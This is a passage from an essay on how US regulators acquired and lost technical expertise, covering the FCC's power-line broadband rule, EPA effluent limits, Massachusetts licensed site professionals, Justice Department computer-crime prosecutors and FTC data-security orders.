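The American Radio Relay League (ARRL), the amateurs' association, asked to see the field tests that the FCC said it had relied on. In December 2004, two months after adopting the rule, the FCC released five staff studies with parts blacked out. Edmond Thomas, the chief of its engineering office, signed the letter explaining that the missing parts were preliminary results or staff opinions. One page was blank except for its heading, "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL" (HF, or high frequency, is the band that amateurs use for long-distance contact).

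ARRL sued. In *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), the D.C. Circuit rejected ARRL's claim that the FCC had abandoned its old protections for licensed users, and it upheld the FCC's refusal to confine BPL to frequencies above 30 megahertz. But it sent the rule back on two other points. The FCC had published only selected parts of its engineers' studies, and an agency that relies on such studies has to let the public comment on them in full. The FCC had also dismissed, in a single sentence, British measurements suggesting that 20 decibels might be the better figure.

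Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, disagreed about the decibel figure. He thought the FCC had explained itself well enough, because the evidence conflicted, the question was highly technical, and the agency had said it would keep its existing figure until it had better data. He accepted the order to release the studies only because earlier decisions bound him. In his view, the disclosure rule, which the D.C. Circuit had created in 1973, had no basis in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, and such additions had slowed rulemaking. Judge David Tatel argued that judges are supposed to weigh the evidence against a rule as well as the evidence for it, and cannot do that if the agency removes the evidence against it. Kavanaugh's argument for deferring to the FCC's expertise is strongest when the FCC's experts agree with its decision, and nobody outside the agency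 could check whether they did without the missing pages.

The FCC released them in the spring of 2009, after ARRL filed another request. ARRL (2009) reported that staff who tested a system in Allentown, Pennsylvania, had written that the line was "NOT A POINT SOURCE" and that the signal had not noticeably weakened 230 metres along it from the equipment that fed it in. This supported the amateurs' view that the line acted as a long antenna, but it did not settle how fast the signal faded with distance away from the line. In another study, a BPL company's technology chief had argued that a system which failed the test would have passed if the distance had been measured differently. The FCC had left in his argument but deleted its engineers' note that it was invalid. According to ARRL's *It Seems To Us* (2009), the staff had also offered two remedies, to keep BPL on overhead lines above 30 megahertz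 or to use the 20-decibel figure with an added correction for height. ARRL was the winning party and chose which passages to publicise, but it was quoting the FCC's own documents.

ARRL obtained the documents but did not get the rule it wanted. In October 2011 the FCC (2011) affirmed its rules with minor changes. It kept the 40-decibel figure and used more than 17 pages to defend it, according to ARRL's *FCC Tightens BPL Interference Rules*, while conceding that a system within the limits could raise radio noise as far as 400 metres from a line. By then the rule mattered less in practice, because commercial interest in BPL was already fading when CommLawBlog's *FCC Invites New Thinking on BPL Technical Issue* (2009) appeared.

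The problem was probably that the FCC's leaders could decide who saw the staff's analysis. To say that lawyers silenced the engineers would be too simple, given who signed the letter. GAO found in 2009 that some chairmen had restricted even their fellow commissioners' access to staff analyses. It recommended that each chairman publish a policy on such access, but the FCC did not follow the recommendation. Several people told GAO that ignoring professional staff also makes it harder to recruit them.

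### Attempts to rebuild

By 2009 the FCC had an Engineer in Training programme, which hired new graduates and promoted them faster as they learned on the job. The agency also offered courses in communications technology and a graduate degree programme in engineering. GAO thought these were positive steps but could not say whether they would make up for the retirements.

In 2018 the FCC started the Honors Engineer Program, which gives recent graduates a one-year post and the chance of a permanent one. It already had an honours programme for lawyers, and Thomas Lenard, in *Kudos to the FCC Office of Economics and Analytics Working Group*, welcomed a plan to copy it for economists. The FCC (2020) said the engineers would work on 5G, satellites and public safety communications. ARRL's *FCC Hiring for Electronics Engineering* describes a similar one-year scheme in which new engineers learn both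 the technology and how the agency makes rules. The FCC is in effect trying to turn its own engineers into hybrid practitioners.

The FCC (2026) opened the programme to economists, technologists and other science graduates in March 2026. Pay for the engineering posts runs from $46,610 to $111,087, according to the FCC's *Electronics Engineer (Honors Engineer) (Honors STEM Program)* (2026). Neither the FCC's 2020 announcement nor its 2026 one included figures on how many earlier recruits had stayed, so it is hard to judge whether the programme works.

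Outside help has been available for much longer. The University of Colorado has had a program combining telecommunications engineering with business and policy since 1971. Graduates of the program are useful to regulators, but also to telephone companies and consultancies that can pay more. The FCC also has a Technological Advisory Council of outside specialists. Marcus Spectrum's *If FCC Can't or Won't Deal with FM Pirates* criticized the council for scheduling a meeting during the country's main communications technology conference.

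Advisers and first-year graduates can do little about the loss of experienced staff, which the FCC expects to continue. Soon after opening the 2026 programme, it published a budget request for 1,294 posts in fiscal year 2027, 110 fewer than the year before. It expects to make most of the reduction through retirements and other departures.

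## Environmental statutes make lawyers and engineers work together, 1969 to 2026

While the FCC's engineering staff was shrinking, Congress was passing environmental laws that forced other agencies to hire scientists. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), passed in December 1969, covered every federal agency that built, paid for or licensed something. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act of 1972 gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the job of setting numerical limits on pollution. Companies and environmental groups could both challenge the agencies' decisions in court, so scientists had to write for judges, and lawyers had to understand the scientists' work.

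### Impact statements

NEPA requires agencies to take a "systematic, interdisciplinary approach" that draws on the natural and social sciences. Before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, they must also write a detailed statement of its effects and the alternatives. Congress did not specify the consequences for an agency that did this badly. The D.C. Circuit addressed this in 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland. The Atomic Energy Commission had told its licensing boards that they could ignore environmental questions unless somebody raised them. The court ordered it to weigh those questions at every stage, and from then on a poor statement could delay a dam or a highway for years.

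Agencies staffed mainly by civil engineers or foresters now needed biologists, hydrologists and archaeologists. For a dam, a hydrologist might predict the flow downstream, and a fish biologist might predict how that flow would affect salmon. A lawyer would check that the draft included real alternatives and responses to critics.

Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) examined whether the newcomers changed anything inside two agencies, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, or only wrote up decisions that others had already made. Taylor found that they had some influence, mostly because of outsiders. An ecologist could not veto a project, but could warn the engineer that an environmental group or another agency would attack a chapter. Fear of delay then gave the engineer a reason to accept changes, especially cheap ones early in the design. Without outside scrutiny,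 the specialists had little leverage. Taylor compared this to science, where researchers are careful partly because rivals will check their work.

Taylor's evidence covers two agencies in the Act's early years, but his explanation also fits the dispute over the FCC's power-line rule, whose opponents could not read the engineers' doubts.

The outside pressure has since weakened. In 2023 Congress limited most impact statements to 150 pages and two years. In 2025 the Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Kavanaugh about a railway in Utah, told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a statement must cover. The Court had long held that NEPA requires agencies to study the damage a project will do but does not forbid them to go ahead. If Taylor is right, specialists inside the agencies will lose influence as the outside pressure weakens.

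### Working out a limit for a paper mill

The Clean Water Act based its limits on what good equipment could achieve. It gave factories until 1977 to match the results of the "best practicable control technology currently available", whatever the condition of the river they discharged into. They could use any equipment that met the limits. In 1977 the Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Stevens, confirmed that EPA could set such limits for whole classes of plants.

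Suppose that EPA's engineers study paper mills with good treatment systems and find an average of 20 milligrams of suspended solids in each litre of waste water (mg/L). Even a well-run mill has bad days, so a daily limit of 20 would put every mill in breach much of the time. EPA therefore multiplies the average by a variability factor. According to a Justice Department brief in a later case, EPA routinely set two such factors for each pollutant, one for a single day and one for a month. With a factor of 1.5, the permitted concentration is

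20 × 1.5 = 30 mg/L.

A limit on concentration alone would let a mill comply by adding clean water. EPA therefore multiplies by the amount of water that a mill normally uses, say 10,000 litres for each tonne of paper:

30 mg/L × 10,000 L = 300,000 mg = 0.3 kg per tonne of paper.

A mill that makes 500 tonnes a day may discharge 150 kg of the pollutant a day, or 0.3 kg per tonne. This allowance does not rise with water use, so a mill that uses 15,000 litres per tonne has to bring its average concentration down to about 20 mg/L. This gives mills a reason to save water, although EPA does not order them to.

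| Step | What engineers and statisticians settle | What lawyers defend |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 mg/L | Which mills to study and what their equipment achieves | That the technology is "practicable", given its cost and benefits |
| Factor of 1.5 | How much a well-run system varies | That a mill can still be liable on a rare bad day |
| Flow of 10,000 litres | How much water mills normally use | That EPA is not imposing water-saving equipment that few mills have |
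| Limit of 0.3 kg per tonne | The calculation | That the public could comment on the data behind it |

In *Weyerhaeuser Company v. Costle* (1978), paper companies challenged all four steps before the D.C. Circuit. EPA had divided almost 300 mills into 16 subcategories and 66 subdivisions, and had hired three consulting firms to help. Its limits allowed for more than 99 per cent of the variation in performance. The companies said they would still break the law when a machine failed, and asked for an exemption for such upsets. The judges refused because every enforcement case would then turn into an investigation of the machinery. On water use, EPA could show that more than half of the mills it had studied already met its flow figures.

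EPA lost on one limit, for mills that make a very pure pulp. To estimate the cost of treatment, it needed to know how much waste these mills produce. It first published a figure of 487 pounds per ton of product, and the industry did not object. After the last round of comments, it obtained new data and changed the figure to 404. In doing so, it assumed that two other corrections cancelled each other out, and it mentioned neither in the record. It then cut the figure to 314 on an assumption that it later admitted was wrong. In court, EPA's lawyers offered a new calculation that gave 292, which would have supported the limit even better.

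The judges sent the limit back because they wanted the agency's own explanation, published while outsiders could still criticise it. The result may have been right, but the lawyers had examined the arithmetic too late. Agencies learned to have lawyers check the engineers' reasoning and data before a rule was final. The disclosure rule that the amateur radio operators used against the FCC in 2008 came from a similar case, a 1973 challenge to EPA's air standards for cement plants.

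### How much science judges should learn

Judges on the same court had argued about their own competence before *Weyerhaeuser*. In 1973 EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act allowed this if the emissions would "endanger" public health, and the evidence was a collection of studies, none of them conclusive. A three-judge panel first struck down the rule, two to one. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) the full court restored it, five to four, and Judge Skelly Wright's opinion discussed the studies at length.

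Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but considered review of mathematical and scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" dangerously unreliable. He argued that courts should instead make agencies disclose their data, admit what they did not know and answer their critics, so that other scientists could find the mistakes.

Judge Harold Leventhal replied that the law required judges to decide whether a rule was reasonable, which they could not do without understanding it. He called for "restraint" but not "abdication", and expected judges to acquire whatever technical background a case needed. In 1974 he had suggested giving appeal courts scientific aides.

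Leventhal was right that a judge who checks only procedure cannot tell a real answer to a critic from an evasive one, and Bazelon was right that a judge who studies the science may misunderstand it. Leventhal in effect wanted judges to have interactional expertise.

In April 1978 the Supreme Court rejected part of Bazelon's method. In *Vermont Yankee*, a nuclear power case in which he had written the lower court's opinion, it ruled that judges could not require agencies to follow procedures beyond those in the Administrative Procedure Act. Five months later Judge Carl McGowan, who had joined Bazelon's opinion in *Ethyl*, wrote the opinion in *Weyerhaeuser*. He pointed out that the lawyers on both sides had had experts "sitting virtually at their elbows" while the judges had none. He asked only whether a reasonable person could have reached EPA's technical conclusions from the facts in the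 record, but he was strict about notice, comment and explanation. Another appeals court soon took the same approach in *BASF Wyandotte Corp. v. Costle*.

The amount of material also limited what judges could do. In a later challenge to limits on chemical plants, Judges Garza, Rubin and King faced a 600,000-page record and more than 3,000 pages of briefs. They divided the opinion among themselves to finish it.

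McGowan also gave EPA less leeway on what the Act meant. He wrote that terms like those in dispute were in ordinary language, which judges could read as well as the agency could. For example, the mills had argued that EPA should consider how well the ocean dilutes waste, but the court concluded from the Act's history that Congress had ruled this out.

Six years later the Supreme Court took a different view in *Chevron* (1984), which also concerned an EPA rule. It held that where a statute was ambiguous, judges had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it, which let agencies settle many mixed questions of law and science. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024), a case about who pays for observers on herring boats. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "agencies have no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities". Judges must now decide which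 reading is best. They may give weight to an agency's view, particularly where it rests on technical knowledge, and Congress can still leave a choice to the agency by using words such as "appropriate".

Judges still review an agency's factual findings with restraint, so the 20 mg/L in the example is about as safe from challenge as it was before. The agency's reading of "practicable" is now easier to challenge. McGowan drew the line in nearly the same place in 1978. Questions that are both legal and technical are harder to place. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein", a word in a statute on drug approval. The day before *Loper Bright*, the Court issued an opinion on air pollution that several times confused nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, and it had to correct the text. The mistake illustrates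 Bazelon's point about judges' trouble with technical material, although a clerk who knew some chemistry would have caught it.

### Journals, clinics and consultants

The Environmental Law Institute started in Washington at the end of 1969, just before NEPA became law. Its *Environmental Law Reporter* (ELR), which began in 1971, collected cases and summarised them for practitioners. ELR's summary of *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Costle* (1978) gives the standard of review the court applied, and the reason for it, in a few lines. The institute also runs short courses and worked with Vanderbilt University's law school on the *Environmental Law and Policy Annual Review* (2010), in which other specialists respond to academic articles.

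Law schools followed quickly, and by 1971 Lewis & Clark in Oregon and the University of California, Berkeley, had environmental law journals. Vermont Law School opened an environmental law centre in 1978 and offered a master's degree to people who were not lawyers. In clinics, students handle real cases under supervision and learn to work with expert witnesses. These clinics can provoke opposition. In 1998, after Tulane University's clinic had helped residents oppose a plastics plant, Louisiana's Supreme Court restricted whom student lawyers could represent.

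Unlike the patent bar, none of these routes tests a lawyer's knowledge of science. Environmental lawyers mostly learned to work in mixed teams, while demand grew for engineers who also knew the law. The Superfund law of 1980 made the owners of polluted land liable for cleaning it up, often even if they had not caused the pollution. Buyers and lenders began to pay consultants to investigate land before a sale, and EPA relied heavily on contractors for clean-ups. In 1986 Congress gave buyers a defence against this liability if they had made proper inquiries before the purchase. A 2005 EPA rule set out who could make those inquiries, such as a licensed engineer or geologist with three years' relevant experience, or a science or engineering graduate with five. The rule gave consultants a legally defined role, though not the authority to decide whether a site was clean, and Massachusetts had already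 gone further.

### Massachusetts lets private experts close clean-ups

A 1983 state law required Massachusetts officials to supervise the clean-up of every polluted site. The state estimated that this would take 519 staff, but by 1990 the legislature was paying for 236. Developers and environmentalists both complained about the delays. The legislature changed the law in 1992, and since 1993 the owner of a contaminated site has had to hire a licensed site professional (LSP), whose signed opinion can close the case. The Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection (MassDEP) manages few sites itself. According to slides published by NEIWPCC (2025), New England's interstate water pollution commission, it is directly involved only in the highest-tier sites.

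The most thorough study is *Rent-a-Regulator* (2006), which the lawyer Miriam Seifter wrote as a student at Harvard. It describes how an LSP scores the site for risk and then approves, in turn, the investigation, the choice of remedy, its construction and any monitoring. The LSP can end the process at any stage by finding that the site poses "no significant risk", and can also decide that a full clean-up is not "feasible". Applying these legal terms takes engineering judgement, so an LSP is a hybrid practitioner, but one who works for the owner.

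In 2006, a science graduate needed eight years of professional experience, five of them directly relevant, to become a licensed site professional (LSP). Someone with only a high school education needed fourteen years, seven of them directly relevant. All applicants had to pass an exam. The licence covered every kind of site, but few LSPs had every skill. One LSP told Seifter that perhaps six to ten of about 500 had training in the most advanced form of risk assessment. The rest had to hire a specialist or work outside their field.

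An eleven-member board, including at least five licensed site professionals (LSPs), grants the licences. It can revoke a licence, suspend it for up to five years or issue a public or private censure, according to the Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Types of Discipline and Other Dispositions*. Under the LSP Board's rules, a team made up of an LSP, a board member from another background and a staff lawyer investigates each complaint.

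The LSP Board's *Summary of Final Disciplinary Actions* (2026) lists 56 public cases since the scheme began, seven of which ended in revocation. One concerns a video store in a former dry cleaner's shop. In 2003 the LSP found very high levels of a cleaning solvent in the soil beside the building. A risk assessor said orally that the cancer risk was over the state's limit, but the LSP did not ask by how much or test the indoor air. MassDEP read the LSP's report and ordered an indoor air test. The assessor then calculated a risk of 6 in 100,000 for a full-time worker and called it acceptable, believing the emergency limit was 1 in 10,000 when it was 1 in 100,000. The LSP forwarded the report without noticing the error, MassDEP corrected it, and everyone had to leave the building.

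The assessor did the calculation without knowing the rule. The LSP was supposed to know both but checked neither. MassDEP caught the error because it still had staff who could understand such a report.

The board suspended the LSP for eight months in 2014, more than ten years after the mistake. Other cases have also been slow. A complaint that MassDEP filed in July 2018, about a hazard in an occupied home, led to a 90-day suspension in January 2026. Only three of the public cases stem from complaints made after 2011. LSPs may have improved or MassDEP may have filed fewer complaints, but the list of cases isn't enough to tell which.

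State law requires MassDEP to audit 20 per cent of the sites that pay its annual fee. MassDEP's *Authority, Mandate, and Funding for Audits* describes three levels of audit. At level 1, an official reviews the paperwork with a checklist. At level 2, an inspector usually visits the site. At level 3, the department examines the whole file and may take samples. MassDEP's *Notifications* lists more than 61,000 audits since fiscal year 2000, of which 86 per cent were level 1.

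Seifter obtained the level 3 audit results from MassDEP. The first three columns below add up to about 100 per cent, so the third seems to include the closures that MassDEP invalidated.

| Fiscal year | Passed | Minor violations only | More work needed | Closure invalidated or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2000 | 29% | 28% | 43% | 5% |
| 2001 | 18% | 31% | 50% | 6% |
| 2002 | 14% | 21% | 65% | 12% |
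| 2003 | 13% | 15% | 71% | 15% |
| 2004 | 19% | 11% | 70% | 21% |
| 2005 | 25% | 4% | 71% | 9% |

Seifter concluded that LSPs routinely approved violations. The figures are alarming, but they do not show how common violations were across all sites. In 2004 MassDEP carried out 131 of these full audits on a population of 6,723 sites. It chose most of them because something already looked wrong, and only 20 to 35 per cent at random. The results of the random audits alone would have been much more informative, but Seifter's article does not give them. The Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Purpose, Scope and Applicability* directs the department to audit a "statistically significant number" of sites each year, but even a large sample will not show how common violations are if auditors pick suspicious sites.

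Later evidence is also hard to interpret. *Lessons from the FY 2011 NOAFs* (2014), published by the LSPs' own association (LSPA), found that 131 of 368 audit findings (36 per cent) came with a notice of noncompliance. Most of those audits were site inspections, so the figure cannot be compared directly with Seifter's. Seifter also reported that temporary solutions, which contain pollution without removing it, rose from 2 in 1994 to 295 in 2004. MassDEP's current table shows only 29 for fiscal 2004. Sites that later reached a permanent solution may no longer be counted there, but the gap is large enough to make the rise doubtful.

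MassDEP's own summary is much more favourable. It lists 45,332 sites closed since 1993, almost 90 per cent of them fit for unrestricted use. That category includes sites with some remaining pollution at levels the rules accept. Seifter found that only 6.5 per cent of sites with long-standing contamination had returned to background levels, the department's goal wherever feasible.

Seifter's main criticism is that LSPs have an incentive to please the owner, who chooses them, pays them and can dismiss one whose advice is expensive. The department even advised owners to shop around. LSPs may also approve clean-ups they designed. The committee that planned the scheme considered having a second LSP review the first one's work, but dropped the idea because the reviewer would bear the liability and receive little of the money. Under the professional rules, LSPs were to "hold paramount" public health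 and the environment, but the board ruled almost at once that these words added no duty.

The state lost capacity as well. The planners had expected to need 324 staff to oversee the private scheme, but by September 2005 there were 165. Budget cuts in 2003 led MassDEP to stop approving plans in advance, even at the most dangerous sites. Where an LSP leaves pollution in the ground, the deed usually restricts what owners may do with the land, and the department could not afford to keep checking that they complied. In one case, a school was about to dig up ground that its deed barred it from disturbing when a local health official who knew about the restriction happened to drive past.

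Seifter proposed that the state hire and pay the LSPs, recover the cost from owners, and keep the most complex sites for its own staff. She did not recommend a return to full state supervision, and she acknowledged that MassDEP had never audited the clean-ups it ran itself, so nobody could say whether officials had done better. The old system also left people living beside polluted land while they waited. On this evidence, the scheme made clean-ups much faster but lowered their quality by an amount nobody has measured. The state could have measured the loss by doing a modest number of random full audits each year and publishing the results.

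### EPA closes its research office

EPA had always employed scientists outside the offices that wrote its rules. Most worked in the Office of Research and Development, which ran laboratories and assessed the toxicity of chemicals. States use many of those assessments when they decide how clean a site must be. In March 2025 a plan to abolish the office became public. Under the plan, no more than half of the people in the office's roughly 1,540 posts were expected to be kept on.

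EPA announced the closure on 18 July 2025. It said that its total staff would fall 23 per cent, from 16,155 in January to 12,448, including resignations and early retirements, and that the changes would save $748.8 million. Some of the scientists were to move to a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, and others to the offices that write rules, where EPA wanted help with a backlog of chemical reviews.

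One argument for putting scientists next to the people who write the rules is that the acetate pulp limit failed partly because nobody explained the engineers' assumptions in time. But scientists in a separate research office can tell rule writers that their number is wrong without answering to the same manager. Courts may also have less reason to defer to an agency with fewer scientists, because it will find it harder to show that its reading of a statute draws on technical expertise. McGowan justified his restraint partly by EPA's technical expertise, and *Loper Bright* allows judges to give weight to an agency's reading when it draws on such expertise.

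An agency could fill some of the gap by hiring consultants, as EPA did for the paper mills, if someone on staff can judge their work. Free outside advice has also become harder to get. Riddle (2026), in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, reported that the federal government had dismissed hundreds of volunteer expert advisers since President Trump took office.

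## Computer crime, data security and privacy become professions, 1986 to 2026

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 made it a federal crime to break into many kinds of computer, but it did not push agencies to hire technical experts the way the environmental statutes had pushed them to hire scientists. Cases under the Act often depend on whether someone had "authorization" to use a computer, which Congress did not define, and few people in law enforcement then knew enough about computers to argue the point. According to a late-1980s report from the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, relatively few places had investigators who worked mainly on computer crime.

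In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the internet. He did not mean it to do damage, but it copied itself far too often, and thousands of machines at universities and military sites slowed down or stopped. A jury convicted him in 1990. On appeal, Morris argued that he had permission to use several computers on the network and had at most exceeded that permission. The appeals court rejected this in 1991, partly because his program got into computers through two ordinary programs, one that delivered mail and one that gave out information about users, and he had not used either for its intended purpose. To argue about "authorization", the lawyers therefore had to know what a mail program was for and how Morris had misused this one.

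Within weeks of the worm, the Defense Department's research agency paid for a response team at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, the CERT Coordination Center. Its engineers took reports of break-ins, worked with software makers on fixes and published warnings. They could not order anyone to act, which probably made victims more willing to report break-ins. CERT counted 6 incidents in 1988, 2,340 in 1994 and 137,529 in 2003, then stopped counting because automated attacks had made the number meaningless.

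The Justice Department built its capacity separately, mostly with lawyers. It formed a five-attorney Computer Crime Unit in 1991, which became the Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section in October 1996. Twenty years later the section had more than 40 attorneys, and nine digital analysts in its laboratory, according to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section Celebrates 20 Years*.

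A few dozen lawyers in Washington could not handle every case, so in 1995 the Department of Justice began to name coordinators in its field offices. Levine (2001), in *The Computer and Telecommunications Coordinator (CTC) Program*, counted 137 of them, with at least one in each US Attorney's Office, the local offices that bring federal prosecutions. In 2001 the department added whole units in some cities, copying the idea from Northern California, where prosecutors had worked closely with the FBI and encouraged local technology companies to report crimes.

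### What a computer crime prosecutor has to learn

Suppose an intruder copies patient files from a hospital's server. The server's log shows the internet address the intruder used and the time of the connection. The prosecutor has to ask whether the server's clock was right and which time zone it used, because internet providers often assign the same address to different customers on different days. An error of a few hours could lead agents to the wrong house.

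A public registry shows which provider holds the IP address. The provider may delete its logs within weeks, so the prosecutor first sends a letter that obliges it to keep them for 90 days, which a second letter can extend by another 90. The prosecutor then needs a further legal document to get the records, and which one depends on the kind of data. A subpoena is enough for the customer's name and address. More detailed connection records need a court order based on specific facts, and the contents of the customer's email need a search warrant. To request the right document, the prosecutor has to be able to tell a connection record from the contents of a message.

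The trail may lead to someone whose computer the intruder had hijacked, and investigators then start again from that machine's logs. If it leads to a suspect, examiners copy the suspect's disk and calculate a hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the copy. The prosecutor has to explain to a jury why matching hashes mean that the copy has not been altered.

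This work takes interactional expertise, not the ability to write software or examine a disk. The prosecutors got that expertise from FBI agents, the section's analysts, company engineers and one another. Under the Department of Justice's *CHIP Guidance*, its standing rules for these prosecutors, the office that supports US Attorneys funds their training and the Washington section helps design it. An earlier version also directed each trained prosecutor to train others in the district.

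That duty matters because experienced people leave. Scott Charney, who led the unit and then the section from 1991 to 1999, went to the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and in 2002 became Microsoft's chief security strategist. The Radio Commission had lost general counsels in the same way, but it was not training anyone to replace them. Despite such departures, the section grew from 5 attorneys in 1991 to 22 in 2001 and more than 40 in 2016, though head counts do not measure how well the prosecutors understand the evidence.

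### The FTC makes law out of settlements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, acts against companies whose weak security lets in the intruders that prosecutors charge. It had no general data security statute, so it relied on Congress's 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices.

The early cases were about broken promises. In 2001 an employee of the drug company Eli Lilly emailed 669 people who had signed up for reminders to take their medicine, including users of the antidepressant Prozac, and every recipient could see the others' addresses. The FTC treated this as deception because the company had promised to keep such information private. In 2005 it went further with BJ's Wholesale Club, a retail chain that had stored customers' card details insecurely. BJ's had made no promise the FTC could call false, so the FTC treated the poor security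 itself as unfair.

Nearly every company settled. A typical settlement required a "comprehensive" security programme that was "reasonably designed" to protect customers' data, with an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. Security lawyers studied these documents to work out what the FTC expected. In 2014 the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog compared the settlements to common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. Lawyers did use the settlements in that way, but judges decide cases after two sides have argued, and most of these settlements came before anyone had tested the FTC's theory or its evidence.

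LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Atlanta, refused to settle with the FTC. A billing manager there had unwittingly shared a file of patients' names, dates of birth, social security numbers and test codes, as The WBK Firm's *Eleventh Circuit Invalidates FTC Cease and Desist Order Requiring “Reasonable” Cybersecurity Measures* describes. The leak came through LimeWire, a program used mostly to swap music. Tiversa, a company that searched file-sharing networks and sold security services, downloaded the file. After LabMD turned down its services, Tiversa gave the file to the FTC, according to Midpage's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*.

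The FTC's case therefore rested partly on technical evidence from a firm with a commercial interest. At the hearing, a former Tiversa employee testified that the firm had made up evidence of the file spreading to other computers. The FTC's administrative judge found Tiversa's evidence unreliable, and in 2015 dismissed the complaint for lack of proof that consumers had suffered substantial injury. The commissioners reversed the decision in 2016 and issued their usual order. By then LabMD had stopped operating. An FTC engineer able to check Tiversa's account early on might have spared both sides several years of proceedings.

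LabMD appealed, and in June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, threw out the order. According to Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the judges assumed for the sake of argument that careless security could be an unfair practice. They objected to the order's wording, which required LabMD to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" (quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation, 2018). The order did not tell the company to stop any specific practice. Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018) reported that the judges also complained that the order required a complete overhaul and "says precious little about how this is to be accomplished".

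Vagueness in an order matters when the FTC tries to enforce it, because the agency must prove to a judge, by clear and convincing evidence, that the company disobeyed. The Eleventh Circuit imagined a hearing in which the FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme would include a certain safeguard and the company's expert testifies that it would not. Nothing in the order would help the judge choose between them. If the judge accepted the FTC's view, the company would learn what the order required only after violating it.

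### Two ways to draft an order

A lawyer likes the word "reasonable" because it covers threats nobody has thought of yet. Courts have applied it to careless drivers and doctors for well over a century. An engineer would want an instruction with a result somebody can look up. For a company like LabMD, the two might draft as follows.

| Problem | A lawyer's clause | An engineer's clause |
|---|---|---|
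| Staff install risky programs | Take reasonable steps to prevent the use of unauthorised software | Block every program that is not on an approved list, scan all computers weekly and keep the results for three years |
| Former staff can still log in | Maintain reasonable access controls | Close each account within 24 hours of the person's departure |
| Software has known flaws | Keep systems reasonably up to date | Install critical updates within 15 days or record why not |

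A judge could decide from the company's records whether it had followed the instructions in the right-hand column, but specific instructions go out of date. An order banning LimeWire by name would have been useless from the start, because a court shut LimeWire down in 2010, three years before the FTC filed its complaint. A company can also follow every instruction on a list and still be insecure in a way the list doesn't cover.

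A mixed team would probably combine the two. It would set a fixed minimum that a judge can check, and require the company to look for new risks every year and record what it did about each. The FTC moved in this direction. Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) pointed out that most of the agency's existing data security orders had similar wording, so much of its work was open to challenge. The FTC's 2019 settlement with DealerBuilt, which sells software to car dealers, listed specific safeguards, including encryption, staff training and a system for installing updates. Later orders also required outside assessors to identify the evidence for their conclusions.

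Anyone who turns the vaguer phrases of AI rules into orders will face the same difficulty. Before punishing a company for failing to use "state of the art" elicitation, an American court would want to know which methods the order had required.

### The FTC's technologists

The FTC had very few engineers to draft the engineer's column. It appointed its first chief technologist, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, at the end of 2010. His successors were mostly academics who came for a year or two, and through the 2010s the agency had only a handful of technologists among more than a thousand staff. Jessica Rich, a former head of its Consumer Protection Bureau, said in Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants* that the agency could not match technology companies' salaries or career prospects, and that nobody wanted to be "the one technologist in the privacy division" whom everyone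 came to with everything. A larger group of technologists might have solved that second problem, which special pay would not have fixed.

In February 2023 the FTC created an Office of Technology, with its own staff and budget. Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* reported that the office would hire about 12 people, roughly doubling the agency's number of technologists. The office's technologists work on investigations as well as policy. They are in a better position than the FCC's engineers were in the power-line dispute, but lawyers still run the FTC's cases.

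The FTC says the office still exists, with Ian Mason as acting chief technology officer. It is harder to tell how many technologists remain, because the recent figures cover the whole agency. Weingarten's *At what cost?* (2026) found that the FTC lost more than 100 employees in 2025 to a scheme that paid federal staff to resign, at a cost of about $7.6 million. National Law Review's *FTC's Proposed Budget Trims Staff* (2025) reported that the agency's proposed budget for fiscal year 2026 had 32 fewer posts in consumer protection and 51 fewer in competition. Meanwhile, the FTC has taken on harder technical work, including its 2026 inquiries into AI companies.

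### Privacy officers and their exams

Companies needed people who could follow the FTC's settlements, but no profession supplied them. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) started in 2000, when few companies had a privacy officer. Breach notification laws then added to the demand. From July 2003 California required companies to tell people when a security breach had exposed their personal data, and by 2018 every state had a similar law. Companies that could once keep a breach quiet now needed someone to decide when they had to notify customers.

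Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two Berkeley law professors, interviewed leading privacy officers for an article published in 2011. The officers said the breach laws and the FTC's enforcement had given them more influence inside their companies. Outside pressure had also given more influence to the specialists in Taylor's study of the Army Corps of Engineers.

Europe went further and made the job a legal requirement. Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required public authorities, and companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The employer may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. In 2016 the IAPP estimated that the rule would create at least 75,000 posts worldwide. By 2019 it estimated that about 500,000 organisations had registered an officer,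 though one officer can serve several organisations. Its own membership grew from about 10,000 in 2012 to about 50,000 in 2019. The IAPP sells training and these are its own estimates, but the profession clearly grew.

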